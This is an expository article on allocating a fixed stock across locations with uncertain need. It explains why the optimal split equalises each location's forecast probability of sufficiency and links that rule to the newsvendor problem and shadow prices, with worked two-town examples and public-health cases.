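# Allocating a fixed budget across locations under uncertain need: the equal-probability rule and its roots in inventory theory

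## One budget, many locations and uncertain need

In a standard operations research problem, a planner must divide a fixed stock among several places before anyone knows how much each will need. The planner has a forecast for each place and wants to leave as little need unmet as possible. Specialists in inventory theory, which studies how much stock to hold and where, have known since at least the 1960s that, under fairly simple conditions, the best division gives every place the same forecast probability of having enough.

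The problem arises wherever stock has to be in place before it is needed. *Online Allocation with Unknown Shared Supply* (Neoh, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of vaccines at clinics, relief supplies at distribution centres and spare parts kept near the machines that may break. Sierra Leone's National Medical Supplies Agency faces it every quarter when it distributes free medicines for pregnant women and young children to health facilities across the country. A facility that runs out may have to wait until the next round. Agency officials estimated that about 42% of what facilities requested went unfulfilled, according to *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026). Some of these shortages occurred while the country as a whole had enough, because some facilities had a surplus, which often expired or went to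 waste before the next quarter, while others had nothing left. Dividing the stock better can reduce that kind of shortage without increasing the total supply.

### Forecasts and shortfalls

A planner has a budget K, the total stock, to divide among N locations. Location i will need an amount Y_i, which is not yet known, and the planner sends it an allocation x_i.

A single-number forecast ("this clinic will need 7 ventilators") is no use here because it doesn't show how wrong it might be. The planner needs a forecast distribution, F_i, which gives the forecast probability that need will be at most any given amount. For example, if a clinic will need 4, 6, 8 or 10 ventilators next week, F_i(6) is the forecast probability that it will need 4 or 6.

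| Need | Forecast probability | Probability that need is at most this | Shortfall if the clinic holds 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4 |

The third column is the forecast distribution. It gives the probability that an allocation will be enough, called the allocation's probability of sufficiency. If the clinic holds 6, that probability is F_i(6) = 0.6. The column can also be read in reverse to find a quantile, the amount that need stays at or below with a stated probability. The 0.9 quantile of this clinic's need is 8, written F_i⁻¹(0.9) = 8. The table jumps from 0.6 to 0.9, so it is unclear what the 0.7 quantile should be. A smooth, steadily rising forecast distribution has no such gaps, so each probability between 0 and 1 has exactly one quantile.

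Unmet need is the shortfall, max(0, Y_i − x_i). The max sets the shortfall to zero at a clinic with spare ventilators, so its surplus can't offset another clinic's shortfall. Expected unmet need is the average shortfall, weighted by forecast probability. For the clinic with 6 ventilators it is 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.0. With 8 ventilators it drops to 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

Two clinics can have the same probability of sufficiency but different expected unmet need. Suppose a second clinic also has a 60% chance that 6 ventilators will be enough, but needs 16 when they aren't. Its expected unmet need is 0.4 × 10 = 4, four times the first clinic's.

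### The problem in symbols

The planner's task is to choose x_1, …, x_N so as to

minimise E[max(0, Y_1 − x_1)] + … + E[max(0, Y_N − x_N)]

subject to x_1 + … + x_N = K, and every x_i ≥ 0.

E is the expected value under the forecasts. The first constraint makes the planner send all K units, which does no harm here because an extra unit can never increase a shortfall. For the same reason, Chung and colleagues can use "at most K" in their version for Sierra Leone without changing the minimum expected shortfall. The second constraint stops the planner from taking stock from one location to supply another. Chung and colleagues also add the stock already on a facility's shelves to its allocation, which makes sense for any real system.

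Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, state the problem in nearly this form for medical supplies in an epidemic. They multiply each shortfall by a constant L, the loss per unit of unmet need. If L is the same at every location, it scales the total loss but doesn't change the best allocation.

Because the objective is a sum of separate expectations, the planner needs only each location's own forecast distribution. The expected total is the same whether or not needs in different places tend to rise together, as they would in a national epidemic. Such correlation does affect how bad the worst weeks are, which this objective does not measure.

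Chung and colleagues count missing units. They considered counting the facilities that run out, which might seem simpler, but rejected it because a planner could then do well by sending nothing to a few of the busiest facilities and using their share to keep the others well stocked. Counting missing units removes this incentive, because a busy hospital that receives nothing has a very large shortfall.

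Leftovers enter the objective too, though the formula doesn't mention them. Suppose two clinics get 6 ventilators each and turn out to need 10 and 4. Total need is 14 against a budget of 12, so 2 units of need would have gone unmet under any division. The actual shortfall is 4, and the extra 2 are exactly the 2 ventilators standing idle in the second clinic. This always holds when the whole budget goes out:

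total unmet need = (total need − K) + total leftover stock.

The planner can't change the bracketed term, so minimising expected unmet need is the same as minimising expected leftovers. One division of the budget is worse than another only if it leaves more units unused on average.

How the budget is divided matters most when the budget is neither very large nor very small. With a huge budget every location has plenty, and with a tiny one nearly every unit gets used wherever it goes. Chung and colleagues found that Sierra Leone's budget was often about as large as the total need beyond existing stocks, possibly because supply adjusts to need over time. In that range, many facilities end up overstocked while many others run short.

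### What the problem assumes

Four assumptions do most of the work.

- The planner decides once. There is no second shipment after the first needs become visible.
- Stock stays where it lands. Locations cannot pass spare units to each other later.
- A missing unit counts the same everywhere, whichever location lacks it and however many others it already lacks.
- The allocation does not change the need. Sending more to a town makes it neither sicker nor healthier.

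The model also makes smaller assumptions, namely that the planner knows K exactly, storing unused units costs nothing, transport is free, and the stock can be divided as finely as needed. Ventilators can't be divided, and Gerding and colleagues suggest working in discrete steps for such goods. Rounding hardly matters with thousands of units, but it might with five.

The fourth assumption determines which goods qualify. Gerding and colleagues include hospital beds, oxygen and ventilators because these treat people who are already ill. They exclude vaccines, which are meant to reduce the forecast need.

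Ventilator allocation can satisfy the fourth assumption without satisfying all the others. In April 2020 the United States had more ventilators than its projected COVID-19 patients required, according to *From predictions to prescriptions* (2020), so any shortage was largely due to where the machines were. That paper's model moves ventilators between states day by day. *A Model of Supply-Chain Decisions for Resource Sharing* (Mehrotra, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020) studies how to divide the federal stockpile of 20,000 ventilators among states, and also lets states share with each other. Both models rightly drop the second assumption, because a ventilator can move from a state past its peak to one approaching it. The one-shot problem applies when all states peak together or transfers would arrive too late. *Stockpiling Ventilators for Influenza Pandemics*, a Texas case study, comes closer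 to that problem by planning for a single peak week. It builds a probability distribution for each site's ventilator need in that week, as the one-shot problem requires, but it seeks the lowest cost of reaching a chosen level of preparedness rather than dividing a fixed budget.

The first assumption, that the planner decides once, fits oxygen allocation poorly. During India's second COVID-19 wave, the central government allotted medical oxygen to states according to projected need. *In Re* (2021), a Supreme Court of India order on essential supplies in the pandemic, gives the figures for Delhi. On 15 April 2021, Delhi's projected need for 20 April was 300 tonnes a day. Three days later, Delhi's government raised its projection to 700. Its allocation was 490, of which suppliers delivered 445. The central government amended its allocation orders five times between 21 and 26 April, so the assumption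 describes at best one round in a long series. The projections were also single numbers with no spread, and a forecast that can more than double in three days badly needs one.

### Two towns

A small example makes the choice concrete. Towns A and B each expect to need 100 units. Both forecasts are normal distributions, the familiar symmetric bell curve, but they differ in standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely outcomes scatter around the expected value. For Town A it is 10 units and for Town B it is 40. About nineteen times in twenty, then, Town A will need between 80 and 120 units, while Town B could plausibly need anything from 20 to 180. (Strictly, the bell curve for Town B puts a probability of about 0.6% on negative need, which is nonsense but small enough to ignore.)

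If each town receives exactly 100 units, each has a 50% chance of having enough, but their expected shortfalls differ. Under a normal forecast, a location that receives exactly its expected need has an expected shortfall of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is 4 units in Town A and 16 in Town B.

Suppose the planner now has 250 units, 50 more than the two towns' combined expected need. How should the planner split them, and how should the planner split 150 units, 50 fewer than the expected need?

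The obvious answer is 125 each in the first case and 75 each in the second. A split by expected need gives these amounts whatever the towns' populations, and a split by population gives them if the populations are equal. Gerding and colleagues describe two common practices among public health officials, dividing by population or by the most recent data on need. In July 2020 HHS (2020), the US health department, set each state's share of the scarce antiviral drug remdesivir equal to its share of the country's hospitalised COVID-19 patients. NPR's *How Feds Decide On Remdesivir Shipments To States Remains Mysterious* (2020) reports that Vermont was offered enough in one August week to treat its hospitalised patients nearly six times over, and that North Carolina received nothing in early July while its cases climbed. The proportional formula can't be blamed alone for this, since HHS's count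 of Vermont's patients differed from the public data, HHS had by then added new admissions to its formula, and some states still held stock from earlier rounds.

Sierra Leone's older method was also essentially proportional. The agency typically set aside 70% of the stock for district medical stores and 15% for each of two groups of hospitals, then divided the districts' share using population, poverty levels, the type of product and the facilities' own requests, which were based on average consumption over the previous three months. When Chung and colleagues replaced this method with forecast distributions and a computer program that minimises expected unmet need, consumption of the medicines in the first five districts rose by an estimated 19%. They used consumption as a stand-in for met need because nobody records the patients who leave without medicine. The estimate is encouraging for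 the new system as a whole, but that system also forecast need better than a three-month average could, so we can't tell how much of the 19% came from the way it divided the stock.

Proportional splits are easy to explain and use data that officials already have, and giving twice the stock to a town with twice the expected need sounds fair. They are also optimal if need is certain. Suppose two towns will definitely need 100 and 50 units and the budget is 120. A proportional split sends 80 and 40, which leaves 30 units of need unmet. No split can do better, because total need exceeds the budget by 30. Sending 100 and 20 does equally well. When need is certain and stock is short, any division of the full budget is optimal as long as no town gets more than it needs, and a proportional split always meets that condition. When stock is ample, a proportional split covers every town's need.

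So the proportional split is correct when the forecasts are never wrong. For Towns A and B, it uses the expected values, 100 and 100, and ignores the uncertainty in them, 10 and 40. This leaves open whether the uncertainty should change the split and, if so, whether the town with the less certain forecast should get the larger share of both the 250 units and the 150.

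## Why the best allocation equalises the probability of having enough

Uncertainty should change the split between Towns A and B, but which town gains depends on the size of the budget. With 250 units, the planner should send 110 to Town A and 140 to Town B, whose need is harder to forecast. With 150 units, the planner should send 90 to Town A and 60 to Town B. Both splits follow from working out what one extra unit would achieve in each town.

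### What one more unit is worth

If the clinic that will need 4, 6, 8 or 10 ventilators holds 6, a seventh helps only if the clinic needs more than 6, which has a forecast probability of 0.4. The seventh therefore cuts expected unmet need by 0.4, from 1.0 to 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. A ninth ventilator helps only if the clinic needs 10, which has a probability of 0.1, so it cuts expected unmet need by 0.1.

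An extra unit at location i meets a need only if the need there, Y_i, exceeds the allocation, x_i. The forecast probability of this is 1 − F_i(x_i), so expected unmet need falls at that rate per extra unit.

To get this exactly for a smooth forecast, count the shortfall one unit at a time. A shortfall of 3 means that the location could have used three more units beyond x_i. The expected shortfall therefore adds up, over every unit beyond x_i, the probability that need reaches that far:

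E[max(0, Y_i − x_i)] = ∫ (1 − F_i(u)) du, with u running from x_i to infinity.

Raising x_i slightly removes a thin slice of height 1 − F_i(x_i) from the start of this integral. The derivative of expected unmet need is therefore −(1 − F_i(x_i)), which Gerding and colleagues also obtain by differentiating the expected shortfall directly.

This rate does not depend on the size of the possible shortfall. The other clinic with 6 ventilators, the one that might need 16, has four times the expected unmet need of the clinic in the table, yet a seventh ventilator is worth 0.4 in either place because one ventilator treats one patient, however many others are waiting. The size of the shortfall affects how many ventilators can be added before the rate falls. In the clinic from the table, the rate drops to 0.1 after two more ventilators, while in the other it stays at 0.4 for ten. A planner with many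 ventilators to hand out would therefore send more of them to the clinic that might need 16.

### Moving units from town to town

An even split of the 250 units gives each town 125. For Town A, 125 is 2.5 standard deviations above expected need, so the chance that it could use another unit is 0.006. For Town B, 125 is 0.625 standard deviations above expected need, and the chance is 0.266. Moving one unit from A to B raises A's expected shortfall by about 0.006 and lowers B's by about 0.266, so the planner should move it.

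The planner can then repeat the comparison for the next unit. Each move makes a further unit slightly more useful in Town A and slightly less useful in Town B.

| Town A's stock | Town B's stock | Worth of one more unit in A | Worth of one more unit in B | Total expected unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 0.006 | 0.266 | 6.50 |
| 120 | 130 | 0.023 | 0.227 | 5.33 |
| 115 | 135 | 0.067 | 0.191 | 4.50 |
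| 110 | 140 | 0.159 | 0.159 | 4.17 |
| 105 | 145 | 0.309 | 0.130 | 4.59 |
| 100 | 150 | 0.500 | 0.106 | 6.01 |

The first five units moved reduce expected unmet need by 1.17 units, the next five by 0.83 and the five after that by only 0.33. At 110 and 140 the two rates are equal, and moving units in either direction increases expected unmet need. Giving Town B all 50 surplus units leaves nearly the same expected unmet need as the even split.

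For any number of locations, suppose an allocation gives location i a lower rate, 1 − F_i(x_i), than location j. Moving a small amount δ from i to j raises expected unmet need by about δ(1 − F_i(x_i)) at i and lowers it by about δ(1 − F_j(x_j)) at j. The fall is larger than the rise, so the original allocation was not the best one. The best allocation must therefore have equal rates at all locations, which means that the probability of sufficiency, F_i(x_i), is also the same everywhere. This shared probability is τ.

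The rule has one exception, because the planner can't take stock from a location that has none. Suppose a village has a 95% chance of needing nothing, so its first unit has a 5% chance of being useful. If a further unit has a 16% chance of being useful everywhere else, the village should get nothing, even though its probability doesn't match the others. The exception never arises where some need is certain, because the first small amount of stock there is sure to be useful.

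### Where the shared level comes from

If F_i(x_i) = τ, then x_i is the τ quantile of need at location i, or x_i = F_i⁻¹(τ). That settles every allocation once τ is known, and the budget determines τ, because the quantiles have to add up to the stock available:

F_1⁻¹(τ) + … + F_N⁻¹(τ) = K.

Each quantile rises as τ rises, so the sum does too, and with smooth forecasts it equals K at just one value of τ. (Forecasts with gaps or with lumps of probability at single values need more care.)

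Gerding and colleagues point out that τ depends on the forecasts and on K, so a planner can't set it in advance. This makes it different from a service target, such as a promise that each clinic will have a 95% chance of having enough. Giving Town A and Town B a 95% chance each would take 282 units. With 250 units, the best shared level is 84%.

### Lagrange's method

The argument from moving stock compares two locations at a time. Lagrange's method, the standard technique for minimising something under a constraint, deals with all N locations together. It adds the budget constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number λ:

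J = L·E[max(0, Y_1 − x_1)] + … + L·E[max(0, Y_N − x_N)] + λ(x_1 + … + x_N − K).

At the best allocation, the derivative of J with respect to each x_i is zero. The shortfall term contributes −L(1 − F_i(x_i)) and the constraint contributes λ, so

L(1 − F_i(x_i)) = λ, and therefore F_i(x_i) = 1 − λ/L.

The right-hand side is the same for every location, so every location has the same probability τ = 1 − λ/L of having enough. Rearranging gives λ = L(1 − τ), which is the fall in expected loss from one more unit of budget. For the two towns with 250 units, λ is about 0.16 if L is 1.

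So far this ignores the requirement that every x_i be at least zero. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which extend Lagrange's method to inequalities, take care of it. (Kuhn and Tucker published them in 1951, but Karush had already written them down in an unpublished master's thesis of 1939.) Each location gets an additional multiplier, which must be zero if the location receives any stock. The outcome is that

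- L(1 − F_i(x_i)) = λ where x_i is above zero, and
- L(1 − F_i(0)) ≤ λ where x_i is zero.

The second line covers the village that probably needs nothing. In *Lagrange multipliers and KKT conditions*, Farina (2025) gives an example with a curved constraint in which these conditions fail at the optimum, but proves that this can't happen when all the constraints are linear, as they are here. Every best allocation must therefore satisfy the two lines above.

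### Why equal probabilities are enough

Equalising the probabilities is necessary for an allocation to be best, but not sufficient. For some objectives, the allocation with equal rates is the worst one available.

One example is the number of clinics that run out, a measure that the designers of Sierra Leone's system rejected. Suppose two clinics each have a normal forecast with an expected need of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the planner has 150 units. If each clinic gets 75, the rates are equal, because an extra unit would lower the chance of running out by the same amount at either clinic. But both will almost certainly run out, and the expected number of clinics that run out is 1.99. Sending 130 units to one clinic and 20 to the other reduces that number to 1.00. By this measure, the even split is the worst way to divide the 150 units.

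Each extra unit at a location reduces expected unmet need by at most as much as the one before it, because the rate of reduction, 1 − F_i(x), never rises as x grows. Plotted against x, expected unmet need is therefore a convex curve, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out. The total across locations is also convex, because a sum of convex functions is convex. When the constraints are linear, this means that if no small change to the allocation reduces the total, no large change does either.

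A short proof makes this precise. Charge each location λ for every unit it receives, and pick x_i* to minimise that location's expected loss plus its charges. Because the loss is convex, the minimum comes where F_i(x_i*) = 1 − λ/L, or at zero for a location like the village. Choose λ so that the amounts x_i* add up to K. Now take any other division of the same budget, x_1, …, x_N. At every location, x_i* does at least as well as x_i:

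L·E[max(0, Y_i − x_i*)] + λx_i* ≤ L·E[max(0, Y_i − x_i)] + λx_i.

When these inequalities are summed over all locations, the charges total λK on both sides and cancel, so the total expected loss under x* is no greater than under x. Since x was any other division of the budget, x* is optimal. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) uses the same steps in a proof about spending an anti-poverty budget, and Farina proves the general version for convex problems.

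*Probabilistic solutions for a class of deterministic optimal allocation problems*, by Cheung, Dhaene and colleagues in the insurance literature, proves the rule without derivatives or charges. For any allocation, the expected total shortfall is the same however needs in different places move together. The planner can therefore imagine that they move in lockstep, so that whenever Town A's need is at its 30% quantile, Town B's is too. If both towns get their 84% quantile, then in this imagined world either both have enough or both run short, and stock never sits idle in one while the other goes without. No other division of the budget can do better in any outcome, so none can do better on average. In the real world one town sometimes has idle stock while the other runs short, but each allocation's expected total shortfall is the same in both worlds, so the best allocation is too. The proof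 also covers forecasts with gaps or lumps.

### The two towns solved

For a normal forecast, every quantile is the expected need plus some number z of standard deviations, and a given probability corresponds to the same z whatever the town. With 250 units the two quantiles must satisfy

(100 + 10z) + (100 + 40z) = 250,

so z = 1. Town A gets 110 units and Town B gets 140. In Georgia Tech's *Standard Distributions* the probability of falling more than one standard deviation below the mean is 0.158655. The bell curve is symmetric, so the probability of ending up more than one standard deviation above the mean is the same, and τ is 0.84.

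The expected shortfalls come from the integral of 1 − F_i(u). Write Φ for the distribution function of a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and φ for its density, the height of the bell curve. Federgruen and Zipkin (1984), in *Approximations of Dynamic, Multilocation Production and Inventory Problems*, give the integral of Φ up to any point y as yΦ(y) + φ(y). It follows that a town with z standard deviations of stock above its expected need has an expected shortfall of

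σ[φ(z) − z(1 − Φ(z))].

At z = 1 the bracket is 0.0833, so the expected shortfall is 0.83 in Town A and 3.33 in Town B. The total of 4.17 is 36% lower than the 6.50 expected under the even split.

With 150 units, the same equation gives z = −1. Town A gets 90, Town B gets 60, and each has a 16% chance of having enough. Expected unmet need is 54.2, against 56.5 for an even split. The improvement is small relative to the total because, in both cases, 50 units are the expected gap between need and budget, which no split can change. The rest equals expected leftover stock, which falls from 6.50 under the even split to 4.17, the same saving as before.

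Town B gets the larger share when stock is ample and the smaller share when stock is short because its need may turn out either much higher or much lower than expected. When stock is ample, both towns have enough for their most likely need, and more of the surplus should go to the town more likely to need it. Town A will hardly ever need more than 125 units, but Town B has a 27% chance of doing so. When stock is short, more of it should go to the town more likely to use it. Town A will almost certainly use 75 units, but Town B has a 27% chance of needing fewer, and some of its stock would then go unused while Town A ran short. With exactly 200 units, each town gets its expected need of 100, and the difference in uncertainty does not affect the split.

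So a less predictable town does not always deserve a bigger safety margin, though one widely used method is built on the assumption that it does. *Optimal Capital Allocation Principles* (Dhaene, Tsanakas and colleagues, 2012), which studies how an insurer should divide its capital among business units with uncertain losses, describes this method as the "haircut" principle. The firm takes a fixed quantile of each unit's loss and scales all of these by the same factor until they fit the total. A health agency would be doing the same if it asked every town to request enough stock to be 95% safe and then cut all the requests by the same percentage.

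The 95% requests for Towns A and B are 116 and 166 units. The table compares the results of cutting these requests to fit the budget with those of the other two methods.

| Method | Split of 250 (A, B) | Expected unmet need | Split of 150 (A, B) | Expected unmet need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability | 110, 140 | 4.17 | 90, 60 | 54.2 |
| Even split | 125, 125 | 6.50 | 75, 75 | 56.5 |
| 95% requests, all cut by the same percentage | 103, 147 | 4.99 | 62, 88 | 60.7 |

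Cutting the requests works fairly well when stock is ample. When stock is short, it does worse than ignoring the forecasts' uncertainty altogether, because Town B's large request reflects a small chance of very high need, which the planner has no stock to spare for. Dhaene and colleagues note that the haircut gives the equal-probability allocation if the firm starts from the right quantile. That quantile is τ, where the requests already add up to K and need no cutting.

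### Formulas for common forecasts

The two-town calculation works for any number of normal forecasts. If location i has expected need μ_i and standard deviation σ_i, the best allocation is

x_i = μ_i + kσ_i, where k = (K − Σμ)/Σσ.

Σμ and Σσ are sums over all locations. The planner gives each location its expected need, then divides any surplus or shortfall in proportion to the standard deviations. Town B's standard deviation is 40 out of a total of 50, so it takes four fifths of any surplus or shortfall.

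Under this formula, the proportional split that health agencies use is optimal whenever every location's standard deviation is the same fraction of its expected need. Suppose need is 100 ± 20 in one town and 50 ± 10 in another. With 180 units, k is 1 and the towns get 120 and 60, which matches the proportional split. But the fractions often differ. If cases arise independently, a town with four times the expected need has only about twice the standard deviation, so need in smaller places is harder to forecast in relative terms. A proportional split then sends small places too little when stock is ample and too much when it is short.

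The normal formula can give a town a negative allocation when stock is very scarce. With 50 units for Towns A and B, k is −3, and the formula gives 70 units to Town A and −20 to Town B. Turken, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *The Multi-product Newsvendor Problem*, credit Lau and Lau with being among the first to notice, in 1996, that a tight constraint can produce negative quantities in this kind of calculation. For these two towns, it happens when the budget is below 75 units, because the bell curve gives Town B a 0.6% probability of negative need. The planner should then send everything to Town A. A forecast that rules out negative need avoids this problem because none of its quantiles is below zero.

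An exponential forecast is one of these. Its density is highest at zero and trails off in a long tail to the right, and it has a single parameter, the scale σ_i, which is both its mean and its standard deviation. Its τ quantile is −σ_i log(1 − τ), with log the natural logarithm. Every quantile is thus the scale times the same number, and the best allocation is

x_i = Kσ_i/Σσ, with τ = 1 − exp(−K/Σσ).

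Gerding and colleagues give an example with two locations whose need forecasts are exponential, with scales 1 and 4. The best allocation is 1 and 4 with a budget of 5 units, and 2 and 8 with 10 units. Each location's probability of having enough rises from 0.63 to 0.86, but the second location gets 80% of the stock in both cases. Town B's share shrank when stock was short, but the second location's share doesn't, because exponential forecasts are all equally uncertain in relative terms. With 5 units, expected unmet need is 1.84 under the best allocation and 2.22 under an even split.

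The normal and exponential formulas are cases of a more general one. Federgruen and Zipkin consider forecasts "of the same form", meaning that each location's forecast is a stretched and shifted copy of a single shape. Normal and exponential forecasts meet this condition, as do gamma, Weibull and Pareto forecasts (often used for skewed quantities) if the locations have the same shape parameter. If the mean and standard deviation are finite, the τ quantile then lies the same number of standard deviations from the mean at every location. The formula x_i = μ_i + kσ_i therefore holds with the same k as before, as long as no allocation comes out negative.

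The planner therefore doesn't have to know the shared shape. Suppose Town A's need is equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120, and Town B's anywhere between 20 and 180. The forecasts are now flat instead of bell-shaped, but Town B's is still four times as spread out, and the best split of 250 units is still 110 and 140. The shape does change the probability of having enough, which is 75% in each town for the flat forecasts and 84% for the normal ones. Turken and colleagues describe a method by Erlebacher (2000) that relies on the same fact. The method uses only the costs and the mean and variance of each product's demand, and it is optimal when the products have similar costs and similarly shaped demand.

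The shortcut fails if the shapes differ, for example if one town's need is steady and another's is usually near zero but occasionally very large. Two forecasts can then have the same mean and standard deviation but different quantiles, so the planner has to find τ from the full distributions.

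## How the shared probability acts as a price in the newsvendor problem

Lagrange's method gave the multiplier λ = L(1 − τ), which is measured in loss per unit of stock. This makes λ a kind of price, although neither town in the example pays for its units. Its role is easier to see in the newsvendor problem, an older problem with a single location and a real purchase price.

### One location that pays for its stock

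A newsvendor decides each morning how many papers to buy. Papers left over at night are worthless, and each customer who arrives after they sell out is a lost sale. *The Newsvendor Problem* (Porteus, 2008) defines the problem as any situation in which someone must choose how much of a resource to have before finding out how much is needed, and knows the costs of having too much and too little. A clinic manager who buys a drug with a short shelf life has the same problem.

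Suppose each unit costs C and each unit of unmet need costs L. If the manager buys x units and need turns out to be Y, the total loss is

Cx + L·max(0, Y − x).

There is no budget here, so the manager can buy any amount. One more unit certainly adds C to the bill. It prevents a loss of L only if need exceeds x, which has a forecast probability of 1 − F(x), so its expected saving is L(1 − F(x)). The manager should keep buying as long as the saving exceeds the cost, and stop where

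L(1 − F(x)) = C, and therefore F(x) = 1 − C/L.

The best stock is the quantile of need at level 1 − C/L. If a vial costs C = $20 and each missing vial causes L = $100 of harm, the level is 0.8. For a town whose need is 100 ± 40, like Town B, the best stock is then 134 vials. If a vial costs as much as the harm it prevents, the best stock is zero.

When a forecast has gaps between the possible levels of need, there may be no stock level with exactly a 0.8 probability of being enough. The clinic that will need 4, 6, 8 or 10 ventilators has a 0.6 probability of having enough with 6 and a 0.9 probability with 8. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) gives the rule for whole units: take the smallest number whose probability of being enough is at least 1 − C/L. If C is a fifth of L, the clinic should hold 8. Comparing savings with cost for each unit gives the same answer.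 The seventh and eighth ventilators each save an expected 0.4L and cost 0.2L, while the ninth would save only 0.1L.

### The same rule in a shop

Shops usually divide the costs differently. The overage cost is what the shop loses on each unit left over, and the underage cost is what it loses on each unit it could have sold but didn't have. The best level is then

underage cost / (underage cost + overage cost),

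which textbooks call the critical ratio or critical fractile. For the clinic, a leftover vial costs C. A missing vial costs L − C, because the clinic suffers the harm L but has saved the purchase price. The ratio is (L − C)/L, which is 1 − C/L again.

A shop works out the two costs from its wholesale price, its retail price and the salvage value, which is what it can get for an unsold unit. If it buys a magazine for $2, sells it for $5 and can return unsold copies for $1, the overage cost is $1, the underage cost is $3 and the best level is 0.75. Turken and colleagues add a cost for each lost sale, which could represent the loss of customers who don't come back. If that cost is $2, the underage cost rises to $5 and the best level to 0.83.

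The formula for expected profit also shows that the shop and the clinic have the same problem. Expected profit is a constant, minus C for each unit bought, minus L for each unit short, where C is (wholesale price − salvage value) and L is (retail price − salvage value + lost-sale cost). For the magazine, C is $1 and L is $6, so 1 − C/L is about 0.83.

When the margin is thin, the best level can be low. If the magazine costs the shop $4 instead of $2 and lost sales have no further cost, the overage cost is $3, the underage cost is $1 and the best level is 0.25. The shop should then expect to sell out three times in four, and ordering enough to avoid this would lose money.

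### From bank reserves to inventories

The idea is much older than the name. In *The mathematical theory of banking*, read to the British Association in 1886 and published in 1888, the economist Edgeworth studied how much cash a bank needs to meet withdrawals. He modelled the daily flows with a normal distribution and calculated the reserve that leaves a given probability of running out. This is half of the newsvendor solution, because it finds the quantile for a chosen probability but does not use costs to choose that probability.

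A bank that holds too much in reserve forgoes interest on the excess, and a bank that falls below its required reserves pays a penalty. *How Well Do Banks Manage Their Reserves?* (2002) used daily clearing-house data to estimate how uncertain deposits were at a group of Mexican banks, and found that most of them held roughly the reserves that the model recommends.

*Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, credits Edgeworth with the origin of the newsvendor model and a 1951 paper with its general form for inventories. In that paper, Arrow, Harris and Marschak (1951), in *Optimal Inventory Policy*, consider an organisation that chooses its stock at the start of a period and knows only the probability distribution of demand. Each unit has a purchase price b₀ and a storage cost c. Each unit delivered is worth a. Running out brings a penalty with two parts, a fixed amount A and a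 further amount B for each missing unit. If the purchase price doesn't fall for large orders and A is zero, their condition for the best stock S* becomes

F(S*) = 1 − (c + b₀)/(a + B).

This is the newsvendor rule, with C = c + b₀ and L = a + B. The paper does not include this equation because its illustration makes the opposite simplification, keeping the fixed penalty A and setting a and B to zero. The penalty for running out is then the same however many units are missing, and the best stock depends on the height of the probability density f, through f(S*) = (c + b₀)/A. A bell curve has the same height at two points, and only the higher of the two stock levels is a minimum. The same problem arose in minimising the number of clinics that run out.

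Arrow and colleagues also discuss earlier writers who, like Edgeworth, started from a chosen probability of running out. They argue that any such choice implies a judgement about the damage a shortage would do, and they calculate that judgement. Suppose demand is roughly normal and an organisation holds two standard deviations more than expected demand, which leaves a 2.3% chance of running out. If there is no fixed penalty for running out, this is the best stock only if a missing unit costs 44 times as much as a unit of stock. With three standard deviations, the figure is 740. They do not think that hospitals or government agencies can estimate the damage precisely, so they recommend using the calculation in both directions and checking a guess about costs against the probability it implies.

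### The price that a budget implies

The newsvendor rule and the equal-probability rule both have the form F(x) = 1 − (price)/L. The newsvendor is given the price C, which determines the probability level and then the stock. A planner with a fixed budget works in the other direction, since the total stock K determines the level τ, and τ determines the price λ = L(1 − τ).

| Budget | Town A | Town B | Shared level τ | Implied price λ |
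|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 90 | 60 | 0.16 | 0.84L |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50L |
| 250 | 110 | 140 | 0.84 | 0.16L |
| 300 | 120 | 180 | 0.98 | 0.02L |

Now suppose the planner charges 0.16L per unit instead of dividing the 250 units between the towns. Each town's manager becomes a newsvendor with C = 0.16L and orders the 0.84 quantile of local need. Town A's manager orders 110 and Town B's orders 140, which add up to the budget even though neither manager knows the other town's forecast. If the planner has only 150 units and charges 0.84L, the managers order 90 and 60.

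A planner who doesn't know the forecasts could find the price by trial. At 0.10L the two managers order 113 and 151 units, 14 more in total than the planner has. At 0.20L they order 108 and 134, which leaves 8 units unclaimed, so the right price is between 0.10L and 0.20L.

A footnote in the 1951 paper points out that the head of a sub-agency can't work out how a decision affects the whole organisation without knowing what the other sub-agencies are doing. But the organisation can announce a set of "intrinsic prices", and if every sub-agency does as well as it can at those prices, so does the organisation. The previous section proved this for the budget problem by charging each location λ per unit. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) uses the same approach for a firm with many items and limited capacity. Once the multiplier is fixed, each item becomes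 a separate newsvendor problem, and an item that already has more stock than its target gets no more. If the items' own best orders fit within the capacity, the multiplier is zero, because extra capacity would not improve the result.

The budget problem needs a price because an unused unit has no direct cost. The planner has already paid for the stock or received it free. A town that paid nothing and cared only about its own shortages would ask for as much as it could possibly use. The price gives each unit in Town A a cost equal to what that unit could have achieved in Town B.

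Charging for stock also discourages towns from exaggerating their needs. If the planner instead cuts all requests by the same percentage, a town gains by asking for more than it needs. At a price of 0.16L, ordering 20 units more than its best order of 140 would cost Town B 3.2L and reduce its expected loss by only 2.2L. But with only two towns, Town B could gain by ordering too little, because this would lower the price of everything it buys. And if the charge were real money, a poor town might order less because it couldn't pay. The charge works best as an entry in the planner's accounts or a step in a calculation.

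### The value of one more unit

Economists call λ a shadow price. *Applications of a constrained mechanics methodology in economics* (2011) defines a shadow price as the change in the best achievable result when a constraint loosens by one unit, and adds that it is the most a manager should be willing to pay for that extra unit.

In the two-town example, raising the budget from 250 to 251 units reduces expected unmet need from 4.166 to 4.010. This reduction of 0.156 is just under λ, which is 0.159 when L is 1, because λ falls slightly as the extra unit is allocated. With 150 units, one more unit reduces expected unmet need by 0.84.

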